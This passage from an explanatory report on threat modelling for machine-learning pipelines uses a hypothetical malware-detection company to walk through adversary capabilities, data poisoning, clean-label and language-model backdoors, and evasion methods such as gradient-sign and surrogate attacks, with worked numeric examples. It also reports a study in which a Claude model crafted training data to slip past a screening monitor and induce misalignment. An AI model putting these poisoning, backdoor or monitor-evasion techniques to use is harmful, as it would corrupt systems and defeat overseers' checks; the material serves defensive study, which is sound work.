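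They also treat credentials inconsistently. Their general discussion of assets includes passwords, tokens and cryptographic keys, but their five categories do not. They say a supply-chain attacker can reach mainly libraries, software packages and build systems, while an insider can reach everything. In the October attack, however, an outsider with a stolen token had the owner's rights over LiteLLM's code, so this distinction is not a reliable guide to what an outsider can reach.

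The malware company should keep the fifteen assets and add entries for pre-trained models, software libraries, the build and release system, access keys, and experiment and lineage records. It should also add whatever starts each round of retraining, because continuous retraining is the only production component in Bitton and colleagues' comparison of research and production pipelines that is missing from their assets. Applications built on language models would also need entries for prompts, retrieved documents and agents' tools.

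With `depends` links between the entries, a query about LiteLLM would return the training server that uses it, the keys on that server and the databases those keys open.

Suppliers are harder to cover. Meta could have listed Mercor as a supplier, along with the data Mercor held. To foresee the route the breach apparently took, it would also have needed to know that Mercor used LiteLLM and that LiteLLM used Trivy. Few suppliers are likely to disclose that much, and the software they depend on may change with every update. A client has more control over the data and access it gives a supplier. The malware company could send its labelling firm only the current week's files and give it a key that opens nothing else and expires when the work is done.

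## What an adversary can reach, know and want

The malware company's list of assets does not identify its likely attackers. Bitton and colleagues describe an adversary by access, knowledge and goal. They define eleven access capabilities, eight types of knowledge and three goals, and give each a code. The codes for knowledge are unreliable because the list skips a number and the attack descriptions use the code for data properties to refer to the task. Analysts should use the names instead.

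### Eleven kinds of access

| Group | Access to | At the malware company |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Pipeline | All the data, code, settings, models and verdicts |
| Model | Model | The file of learned numbers |
| | Predictions | Verdicts on files, whoever submitted them |
| Data | Raw data | Collected files, before preparation |
| | Training data | The prepared features that the model learns from |
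| | Labels | The "malicious" and "benign" marks on those files |
| | Validation data | Separate files for checking a finished model |
| | Surrogate data | A similar collection of files from another source |
| Queries | Score-based queries | Submit a file and receive "malicious 83%, benign 17%" |
| | Decision-based queries | Submit a file and receive only "malicious" |
| Inputs | Sensor data | Control over what the scanner observes, as with an app that behaves innocently while under test |

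Surrogate data is the odd one out, because the adversary gathers it elsewhere and the company can't take it away.

Scores help an attacker much more than decisions alone. Suppose a malware author can add harmless text at any of 40 places in a file. If the detector returns scores, 40 queries show where the text lowers the "malicious" score most, even if the verdict never changes. The author may learn very little from decisions alone, because all 40 could be "malicious".

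The list has no entry for an adversary who can submit a file but never sees the result. A criminal who emails malware to a stranger is in this position, because only the stranger sees what the scanner reports. Sensor access comes closest, but all five evasion techniques in the catalogue also assume at least decision-based queries. An analyst should add blind submission as a twelfth capability.

### What the adversary knows

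An adversary with *perfect knowledge* knows the whole pipeline. Four of the other types of knowledge concern the model and its purpose: the exact model, the algorithm with its *hyperparameters* (settings chosen before training), the algorithm alone, or only the task. Anyone who reads the malware company's advertising knows the task. The remaining three types concern data: the training data with the exact recipe for its features, the raw data without the recipe, or only statistical properties such as the proportion of malware.

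Adversaries who gain access to a system can often use it to learn how the system works. Someone who copies the model file can still study it after the company has cancelled their password. Retraining the production model gradually makes what they learn from the copy less accurate, but it doesn't affect what they know about the task.

Knowing about a model doesn't necessarily give an attacker access to it. If a company has adapted a public model, an attacker can download and study the original, but the download doesn't reveal what the company changed or let anyone query or replace the deployed copy.

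Bitton and colleagues also use "access" for both reading and writing. They list access to training data as a requirement for planting poisoned samples and for some attacks that only extract information. A data scientist with read-only rights can steal the training set but can't poison it, while an outsider whose submitted files enter the set can poison it without seeing the rest.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy also known as AI 100-2, separate the two more clearly. For predictive systems they list six capabilities:

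- control of some training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the inputs to a deployed model
- control of source code, including outside libraries
- query access
- *label limit*, which is really a restriction: the adversary can plant samples but can't choose their labels

They treat read access mainly as a source of knowledge, and they sort that knowledge into three levels. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, a *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals, and a *grey-box* attacker is somewhere in between.

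NIST's source-code control is a useful addition to the eleven capabilities that Bitton and colleagues list. The attacker who published a malicious version of LiteLLM could run code on any training server that installed it, and the closest of the eleven is access to the entire pipeline. Bitton and colleagues are more precise about queries, because NIST's single category covers both scores and decisions. The malware company could keep the eleven names, add source code and blind submission, and record whether each adversary's access allows reading, writing or both.

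### What the adversary wants

*Tampering* violates integrity, *denial of service* violates availability, and *information disclosure* violates privacy. These goals describe the damage rather than the attacker's motive. For example, a malware author who wants ransom payments has tampering as a goal, because the classifier must first pass the malware as benign.

Bitton and colleagues treat a large number of wrong predictions as a loss of availability, so the line between the first two can depend on how many predictions are wrong, but they set no threshold. They also treat inputs designed to take a very long time to process as denial of service.

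An adversary may seek information disclosure only as a means to another goal. Vassilev and colleagues note that copying a model is often a step towards other attacks, since the copy gives the attacker white-box knowledge. For example, a malware author with no interest in selling a classifier might still steal one to practise attacks on it. An analyst who records only one goal per adversary could wrongly dismiss this threat.

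NIST lists the same three attacker goals for predictive systems under other names. For generative systems, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add *misuse enablement*, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. This goal applies to a chatbot that refuses to write malware, but not to a malware classifier, which has no such restrictions.

### Three adversaries of the malware company

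| | Paying customer | Labelling contractor | Insider on the training server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | Verdicts on the customer's own files | Files sent for labelling | Training data, labels, code, settings and new models |
| Can write | Files that the company may collect | Labels | Everything on the server |
| Can query | The live service | Nothing | A private copy of the model, without limit |
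| Knows | The task | The task and some raw data | Nearly everything about training |
| Can attempt | Evasion, copying the model, slow inputs, planting files | False labels, leaking files | Poisoning, swapping the model, stealing data or the model, preparing evasion on a copy |

**The customer**

The first column applies when the company runs the classifier on its own servers. If the product runs on the customer's computer, the model file is there too, and a skilled customer may be able to extract it.

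That customer could then use *gradients*, which show how a small change to each feature of a file would raise or lower the model's error. The customer computes the gradient of *L*(*f*(*x*; θ), *y*) with respect to *x*, where *f* is the model, θ its learned numbers, *x* the file's features, *y* the correct label and *L* the measure of error. The training data do not appear in this expression, but Bitton and colleagues require perfect knowledge of the pipeline, including the training data, for gradient-based evasion. An analyst who applied that requirement literally would wrongly conclude that the customer could not carry out this attack.

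The contractor can't query the trained model but, like anyone who can write labels, can mark malware as benign. Every poisoning technique in the catalogue requires some ability to query the model, so an adversary can do harm without meeting the catalogue's requirements.

The contractor gets no feedback on whether the next model learned the false labels, but would get it by subscribing to the product. The company should therefore build each profile around a person and all the roles that person could hold, rather than around a job title.

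**The insider.** An intruder with an insider's password has the same access but less knowledge, and may spend days finding the right folder. If the company keeps its validation files on another machine, even the insider can't be sure that a poisoned model will pass the checks. Read access to those files would be enough to let the insider adjust the poison until the model passed.

### Named adversaries in a radio network

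*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) uses the same adapted ontology to build such profiles for mobile networks. A radio access network links phones to the rest of the mobile network. The open version, O-RAN, lets operators combine parts from many suppliers and uses machine learning for jobs such as choosing which cell serves each phone.

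The paper names six possible adversaries inside this system: application developers, core software developers, suppliers of the software that isolates applications in containers, hardware suppliers, users' devices, and outside providers of data or models. These insiders need not be hostile themselves. Criminals, activists or states might break into a supplier and use its position, so the attackers' capabilities depend mainly on which supplier they compromise.

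An application developer who controls only data collection can reach raw data. If the application also runs the training, the developer can reach the training data and hyperparameters. The container and hardware suppliers can reach everything. A phone can send false measurements and observe which cell the network assigns to it, which amounts to sensor access plus decision-based queries. If false measurements led the model to rate one cell as best for every phone, the network would assign every phone to that cell, causing a denial of service.

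Habler and colleagues contradict themselves about outside providers. In their text, they assume that a provider has full knowledge and control of the training set, the training process and the model, but in their summary table they give it only the capabilities of a phone. The text is more accurate than the table for a firm that supplies the model. It overstates the knowledge and control of labelling firms, which they put in the same category, because a labeller may control only the labels. The malware company should split this category before using it.

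### Do attackers like these exist?

Fifteen of the 21 techniques in Bitton and colleagues' catalogue calculate or estimate gradients, either on the target or on a stand-in model. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese and colleagues questioned whether anyone outside research does this. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group, a collaboration between industry and academia, could not identify an attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real attack.

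*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the point to network intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins in network traffic. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence, and reports their view that the most practical attacks are simple blind changes, made without knowledge of the model or queries to it. The catalogue has no category for these attacks.

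The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a defender who catches an altered file can seldom tell how its author chose the alterations. Intrusion detectors are also a favourable example, since outsiders are not supposed to query them, whereas malware authors can buy a scanner and test their files against it.

An attacker may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to pick promising places in a file to change, then tries several changes and keeps the best. An adversary without gradients could follow the same procedure but pick the changes at random. This would probably take more attempts, so its success would depend heavily on how many queries outsiders can make.

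*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what third parties could reach in one of their projects. In 32.8% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs, and in 25.1% they could reach nothing. Another 25.1% of participants left at least one of the relevant questions unanswered. Only 4.1% reported the access to both the model and its inputs that white-box evasion requires, while 34.6% reported the access needed for black-box evasion.

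The next table compares the number of queries that participants allowed with the minimum that published attacks needed. About 19% of participants did not say how many queries they allowed.

| Queries | Participants allowing this many | Black-box evasion papers needing this many | Model-copying papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
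| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on query numbers that are rare in practice. That is true of the middle rows, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher or absent. The last three rows add up to 24.1% of participants, so these attacks remain possible against roughly a quarter of the systems.

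Training data were harder to reach directly, with 6.6% of participants reporting public access. Indirect access was more common, as nearly half adapted models from third parties and many took some of their training data from public sources. However, in 13 of the 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey, the attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the training set, and few participants took that much of their data from public sources.

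The figures probably understate the danger from a paying customer. Grosse and colleagues grouped clients with employees and counted only third parties as outsiders, so a service open to every subscriber but not to the public would appear closed in their results. Participants also described their own systems, and some may not have known all the ways to access them.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, asked 12 professionals in security or machine learning which threats worried them. The participants rated information disclosure and data tampering as the most critical threats to machine-learning models, and denial of service was among those that worried them least. Eight were also asked about attacks on neural networks. Five of them chose poisoning as the most likely description, two chose altered inputs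 and one chose reverse-engineering the model.

Twelve people are too few to show what industry thinks, let alone what attackers do. False alarms would also give the malware company reason to rank denial of service higher.

The academic half of the study, with 15 students, tested hacking exercises as a teaching method, so it provides little evidence about real adversaries. One exercise does show that an attacker's knowledge of a system can far exceed their access to it. The students attacked a bakery's chatbot, playing the person who had built its entire pipeline. They knew how everything worked and could see the training data, but they changed the model by sending it chat messages, from which it learned. Kakkad and colleagues asked them to make the chatbot mistake one cookie for another product.

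### Adversaries who work together

Bitton and colleagues allow an attacker to be a group, but they match each technique to one set of capabilities. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of collusion against machine-learning systems, examines what happens when separate adversaries help each other. Someone trying to evade a classifier may send thousands of queries and keep only the answer that worked. Another adversary could buy the rest and train a copy of the model on them.

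For the malware company, this weakens any per-account limit. If each customer may submit 100 files a day, ten customers who share their results can submit 1,000 between them.

Duddu and colleagues write an adversary as a tuple, an ordered list, of seven sets:

TM = (Obj, Role, Cap, Opt, K_M, I, K_D)

The sets cover the adversary's objectives, roles, capability, optimisation, knowledge of the model, interaction with it and knowledge of the data. "Capability" here refers only to whether the adversary breaks the rules of the role or exploits what the role reveals without breaking them. "Optimisation" refers to whether the adversary adapts each query to earlier answers.

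The customer and contractor could look like this:

| Set | Customer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Evasion | Poisoning |
| Role | Client | Data provider |
| Capability | Malicious | Malicious |
| Optimisation | Adaptive | Non-adaptive |
| Knowledge of the model | Black-box, decisions only | No access |
| Interaction | Up to *k* queries | No access |
| Knowledge of the data | No overlap with the training set | Partial overlap |

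Duddu and colleagues write that such tuples can be combined but do not define the operation. The obvious choice is to merge each pair of sets and keep the stronger entry where they conflict. The merged adversary can write labels, query the model and see part of the training data. The contractor could label as benign every file with a certain pattern, and the customer could add the pattern to malware and check whether the next model classifies the malware as benign.

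However, merging the sets loses the order of events. The false labels have to arrive before training, and the customer's test can only come afterwards. Merging also assumes that the partners share everything, which criminals who distrust each other may not do.

When two adversaries work together, one's attack can also produce knowledge that neither had at the start. Duddu and colleagues tested this with collections of face photographs. One adversary copied a model, and the other used such copies to infer whether 45% or 55% of the training photographs showed people of one sex. The accuracy of this inference rose from 70% with independently trained practice models to 98% or 99% with the copies.

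The gains were smaller when one adversary reconstructed training images to help another identify which images the model was trained on. On one dataset, replacing half of the second adversary's own images with reconstructions raised the share of training images detected at a fixed low false-alarm rate from 1.5% to 3.5%. Replacing three-quarters raised it only to 2.1%, possibly because errors in the reconstructions accumulated.

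Colluding attackers can also hinder each other. Duddu and colleagues predicted that poisoning a model would make it harder to copy, and on one image dataset the copy's agreement with the original fell from 67% to 40%. But the poisoning also cut the original's accuracy from 62% to 34%, so the test is weak evidence about poisoning subtle enough to escape notice.

They ran all five tests in the laboratory, and they argue that attackers would trade in this way partly by comparison with other crimes, such as the sale of stolen data. They also found that a stronger partner may not need help. A customer who has already extracted the model file from the product gains nothing by buying a copy. For the malware company, the first pairs to examine are those where each partner supplies something the other lacks, such as a contractor who can change labels and a customer who can see the results.

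## Threats to training data and to the models built from it

A labelling contractor who marks malware as benign does damage only after a model learns from the false labels and the company deploys it. Bitton and colleagues call this threat *model corruption*, in which an adversary causes the system to deploy a corrupted model. Their example is a malware classifier with a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes the classifier label particular malicious files as benign.

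### Eight techniques from three choices

The catalogue lists eight poisoning techniques, one for each combination of three choices that the attacker makes.

An attacker with perfect knowledge of the pipeline can work out what data to plant by calculating gradients on the company's own model. Without that knowledge, the attacker can train a *surrogate*, or stand-in model, on similar data and calculate gradients on that, hoping that poisoned data that harms the surrogate will also harm the real model.

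The attacker also chooses which errors to cause. A *targeted* attack violates integrity by making the model misclassify particular files, such as those from one malware family. An *indiscriminate* attack violates availability by making the model misclassify files in general until it is unusable. Poisoned data can distort either the model's learned parameters or the feature selection that precedes training.

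| Attacker's aim | Gradients from the company's model | Gradients from a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| The model misjudges chosen files | AT6 | AT7 |
| Feature selection picks the features the attacker wants | AT8 | AT9 |
| The model misjudges files in general | AT10 | AT11 |
| Feature selection picks a worse set of features | AT12 | AT13 |

In their descriptions, Bitton and colleagues give these techniques the code for evasion rather than model corruption. An analyst should file them under model corruption, because blocking crafted inputs at inference does not repair a model that has learned a wrong rule.

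Feature selection can be an easy target because it either keeps a feature or drops it entirely. Suppose the malware company ranks features by how much more often they occur in malware than in benign files, and has room for one more feature. Permission to read text messages occurs in 60% of the malware and 10% of 1,000 benign files, a gap of 50 percentage points. Contact with an unknown server occurs in 55% of the malware and 10% of the benign files, a gap of 45 points.

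An attacker now submits 53 apps that read text messages but contact no unknown server. All 53 are harmless and correctly labelled. The gaps become 45.47 and 45.50 points, so the company keeps the server feature and drops the permission. The next model can't use the permission, however strongly it indicates malware.

### Choosing the poison

To find the most damaging poison, the attacker solves one optimisation problem with another inside it:

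max over *P* of *L*(*D*_target; θ\*(*P*)), where θ\*(*P*) = argmin over θ of *L*(*D*_clean ∪ *P*; θ)

*P* is the poison, *D*_clean is the genuine training data, and *D*_target is the set of files, with their correct labels, that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. As before, θ is the model's learned parameters and *L* is its error.

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, which finds the numbers θ\* that give the smallest error on the clean data and the poison together. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the poison that gives this trained model the largest error on the target files. The attacker doesn't control the training, so they have to predict what the company's algorithm will learn from each candidate *P*. Retraining a model for every candidate would be slow, but the attacker can reduce the work by using gradients to estimate how a small change to a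 planted file would alter the finished model.

For an attack on feature selection, the inner problem is the selection algorithm. For an indiscriminate attack, *D*_target is a sample of ordinary, untainted files. Bitton and colleagues put these files in the inner problem instead. This must be a slip, because a model retrained only on them would not depend on the poison.

An attack on a classifier with a single feature is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the classifier gives each file a suspicion score and labels it malicious if the score exceeds the midpoint between the average benign and average malicious scores in its training data. The 100 benign files average 2 and the malicious files average 8, so the threshold is 5. The attacker's malware scores 5.5, and the classifier detects it.

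The attacker plants 10 files that score 24, labelled benign. At the next retraining:

- benign average = (100 × 2 + 10 × 24) / 110 = 4
- threshold = (4 + 8) / 2 = 6

The malware still scores 5.5 and now passes.

A range check, which rejects records with implausible values, would stop this attack, because a score of 24 for a file labelled benign is three times the malware average. If the company rejected any file labelled benign that scored above 5, the attacker would need 200 files scoring exactly 5 to raise the benign average to 4. That is twice the number of genuine benign files, so anyone who counted the new files would notice the increase.

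A more modest attack would be harder to spot. If the attacker first edits the malware until it scores 5.2, 16 planted files scoring 5 are enough to raise the threshold above that score, to about 5.21, and all 16 pass the range check.

But with only one feature, the attacker can't shift the threshold without also letting through everyone else's malware that scores between the old and new values, and the company might notice the drop in detection on its test files. A real classifier uses many features, so an attacker can tie the error to a pattern that almost no other file contains.

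### Backdoors with correct labels

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) describes such an attack on classifiers of Windows programs. The attacker adds a *watermark*, a chosen pattern, to harmless programs and submits them to platforms where security companies collect files. Antivirus engines correctly label the programs benign. A classifier trained on them learns to treat the watermark as a sign of a benign file, and the attacker then adds the watermark to malware. In the two-level problem, *D*_target is every malicious file with the watermark, including files the attacker has not yet written.

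Attacks with correct labels are called *clean-label* attacks. The paper treats them as practically necessary here because the antivirus engines, not the attacker, assign the labels. Yang and colleagues' later work on causing false labels weakens that argument. But correct labels also help the attacker because an expert who rechecks them will find nothing to correct.

The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that the attack worked against both a neural network and a classifier built from decision trees. The attacker needed only black-box access and a small fraction of poisoned samples, such as 2%.

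### Who can write to training data

For poisoning to succeed, the attacker has to get records into the training data, the company has to retrain on them and deploy the result, and a targeted file then has to reach the new model. The catalogue also lists query access as a precondition, but the labelling contractor could poison the data without it. An indiscriminate attacker doesn't need to send the model a file, because customers' own files will trigger the errors.

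The experts Bitton and colleagues consulted gave poisoning relatively low severity scores, which the researchers attribute to the need for write access. How hard that access is to get depends on where the data come from.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can tamper with training data drawn from the public web. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains can choose what later users download from it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images.

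Carlini and colleagues bought lapsed domains and logged the requests to find out whether people still downloaded collections like these. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then trained an image classifier on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

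Wikipedia was open to a different attack. Developers train models on periodic snapshots of it, and the snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before the software copied it. The snapshot would keep the edit even if moderators soon undid it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot, although they expected bans and edit limits to keep a real attacker well below that.

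These figures describe the web of 2022 and 2023. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets began to include *cryptographic hashes*, short fingerprints that reveal any change to an image. Checking the hashes blocks the lapsed-domain attack, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million matched their originals. Carlini and colleagues searched two collections for signs of earlier use of the attack and found none.

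Write access is therefore easy to gain when the data come from the public and hard to gain when a company's own staff produce them. Few participants in Grosse and colleagues' survey reported public access to their training data, so the experts' premise may hold for most of those systems. It does not hold for a malware-detection company, which has to collect files from strangers. An outsider can also gain write access by breaking into a web server, a route that an attack graph can show.

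### How much poison an attacker needs

In the midpoint example, the attack's success depends on what share of the data is poisoned. With 1,000 benign files instead of 100, the attacker would have to plant 100 files instead of 10 to move the average to 4. If backdoors followed the same rule, large training sets would offer some protection.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones. The planted documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that a poisoned model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

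At every model size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor, while 100 were too few. The largest model was trained on 260 billion *tokens* (words and word fragments), and the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of them, or 0.00016%. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for this model would mean planting about 155,000 documents of the same length.

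The trigger probably explains the difference from the midpoint example. Every genuine benign file pulls the benign average back towards 2, but ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so it provides little evidence against the planted rule. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

They found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, which adapts a trained model with a smaller set of examples. The poisoned examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

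The number 250 is not a general limit, though. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor weaken slowly during further training on clean text. They did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

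Later results are mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter model with poison in 0.1% of its initial training data. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts. The success rate was 0.2% after initial training, 22.5% after the next stage of training and 20.0% after the last. A developer who tested the model only after initial training would have found almost nothing. The result comes from a single training run, which used more than 200 times as much poison as Souly and colleagues did.

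*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how much planting comments that favour an entity in public online discussions shifted models' preference towards it. With poison at 0.1% of tokens, the smallest model preferred the favoured entity 74% of the time, up from 55% without poison. Instruction fine-tuning reduced that rise to about 40% of its original size. Models ten or more times larger kept less than 15% of the effect.

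The malware company shouldn't expect later training to remove a backdoor in this way. It retrains on a growing collection of files, so every new model will learn the same rule from planted files that stay in the collection.

### What screening can miss

Data validation has to detect a few hundred planted records among millions, and a careful attacker will have designed each one to look normal. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested a monitor similar to those that Anthropic uses to screen training data. They told a Claude model to write data that would pass the monitor but make a small research model *misaligned*, meaning that it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not intend. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded when given enough attempts.

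Balcells Obeso and colleagues deliberately made the contest one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. An outsider would rarely have unlimited practice against a company's private checks. The malware company can limit such practice by keeping its validation rules secret and not telling submitters which files it rejected.

The company might also test a suspicious batch of files by training a model on that batch alone. If the model behaved normally, the batch would seem safe to add. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this test can fail because clean data sometimes strengthens the effect of poisoned data.

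In the main experiment, a language model instructed to answer only in German continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the same model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these exchanges, never answered Michael in German. With 100,000 similar lists added, written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Extra training on Michael's poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the largest mixture required, still produced no German.

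Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and training favours the task. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, as

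*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c))

where *n*_p and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to linking German with the task and with the name. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is then 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching examples. They chose those constants by hand, so the agreement with the experiment is weak evidence for the explanation. The formula also fails to predict that enough poison can work without clean data, as it did in a second model with about 50,000 examples.

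Most of these experiments used two small language models, but the effect also appeared in a simple image classifier, which is closer to a malware scanner. The poison consisted of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. After training without clean images of those digits, the model classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%, so the clean images spread the backdoor to digits the attacker had never poisoned. Patched images of 0 to 4 were nearly always classified as 7 with or without the clean images, so the poison was already dangerous on its own.

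The malware company should therefore train one model on its usual data and another on the same data plus the suspicious batch, then compare them. The two models may differ only on files that contain the trigger, which the company doesn't know. However, the effect that Clarke and colleagues found depends on a trigger that is present in the poison and absent from the clean data, so the company could look for feature combinations that are common in the batch and almost unknown elsewhere. It could then add them to ordinary malware and see whether the model trained with the batch lets it through.

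## Wrong outputs and denial of service at inference

An adversary who can't alter the training data can still attack the finished model through its inputs. Bitton and colleagues list three such threats. In *evasion*, the adversary makes the system give a wrong output for a specific input, such as classifying malware as benign. *Wrong-prediction flooding* causes so many errors that the model becomes useless. In *model denial of service*, crafted inputs take so long to process that other users lose the service.

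### Five ways to find the harmful change

In all five evasion techniques in the catalogue, the attacker looks for small changes to an input that increase the model's error. The techniques differ in what the attacker needs to carry them out.

| Technique | What the attacker needs | Source of the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| AT1 | The model's learned numbers | Calculated on the real model |
| AT2 | Scores for submitted files | Estimated from changes in the score |
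| AT3 | Verdicts alone | Estimated from where the verdict flips |
| AT4 | Data similar to the training data | Calculated on a surrogate model |
| AT5 | The training data itself | Calculated on a surrogate model |

Suppose the malware company's classifier multiplies each of 100 features by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and calls a file malicious if the total is above zero. The attacker's file scores 0.25. If the attacker has the model file, the fast gradient sign method gives the changes in one step:

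*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x*; θ), *y*))

As before, *L* is the model's error on a file with features *x* and correct label *y*. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each feature, up or down, and ε sets the size of every shift.

With ε = 0.05, each feature moves the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 towards "benign". One shift is too small to matter, but all 100 together lower the score by 0.5, from 0.25 to −0.25. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.05. In a neural network the gradient varies with the input, so later versions of the method take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

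An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the gradient by testing one feature at a time. In this example, the attacker can find the sign of every weight with 101 queries. The ZOO attack estimates gradients from scores in a similar way.

HopSkipJump needs only the classifier's verdicts. It starts with an input already classified as benign and repeatedly halves the distance to the original malware until it finds the point where the verdict flips. Even a tiny shift there can change the verdict, so the attacker tries many random shifts and averages the directions of those that produce "benign" to approximate the gradient. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

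An attacker can avoid most of these queries by using a surrogate, as in poisoning, and submitting only the finished file. This works because inputs crafted to fool one model often fool another that performs the same task (*transferability*), even if the two differ in algorithm, settings and training data.

The linear classifier shows why a rough copy can be good enough. Suppose the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the company's on 80 of the 100 features. Then 80 shifts push the real score down and 20 push it up, for a net fall of 60 × 0.005 = 0.3. The score drops from 0.25 to −0.05, so the file passes at the first attempt. If the signs agreed on only 70 features, the fall would be 0.2 and the attack would fail.

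Real models seem to agree in a similar way. Vassilev and colleagues report several studies in which separately trained models learned overlapping boundaries between classes. They also cite work that traced an attack's success to how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

Training the surrogate on the company's own data should make it more similar to the company's model, but the attacker has to get the data first. This is easy if the company trained on a public collection. If the attacker has to break into the training server, the model file may be there too, in which case the attacker would not need a surrogate.

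### Working files, physical objects and query limits

The formula assumes that every feature can change by 0.05, but many malware features can't. An app either requests permission to read text messages or it doesn't, and removing the request may break the app. Features also depend on each other, so adding a software library to change one may change ten. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which attacks designed for images produced impossible network traffic or other unusable inputs.

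If the attacker could safely alter only 40 of the 100 features, shifts of 0.05 would lower the score by 0.2 and the classifier would still catch the file. But the small ε comes from image research, where a person should not notice the change. Malware only has to run, so the attacker can use larger shifts. Shifts of 0.1 in the same 40 features would lower the score by 0.4, which is more than enough to evade the classifier.

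An attacker who alters a physical object again has to be subtle, but also doesn't control the camera, so the change has to work across different distances, angles and lighting conditions. One solution is to calculate a change that works on average across many simulated views. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

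Known attacks outside the laboratory are cruder. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, all by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The sample excludes pages that fooled the detector completely, so it can't show whether more sophisticated attackers were succeeding unnoticed.

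Query limits mainly hinder attackers who estimate gradients. At 100 files a day, 1,000 queries take one customer ten days, and if the company retrains in that time, the early answers describe an old model. Withholding scores stops AT2 but leaves AT3 possible. Neither measure does much against an attacker who uses a surrogate. An attacker can also look for a *universal* change, one that works on most inputs, and so make the queries only once. Researchers found one that worked against a malware detector from the security company Cylance.

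### When errors flood the system

Bitton and colleagues' table of attacks lists no techniques for wrong-prediction flooding or model denial of service, so an analyst has to supply them. Indiscriminate poisoning is one cause of flooding. Crafted inputs cause errors only on the attacker's own files, but they amount to flooding when those errors use up something other people need, such as the time of staff who check alerts.

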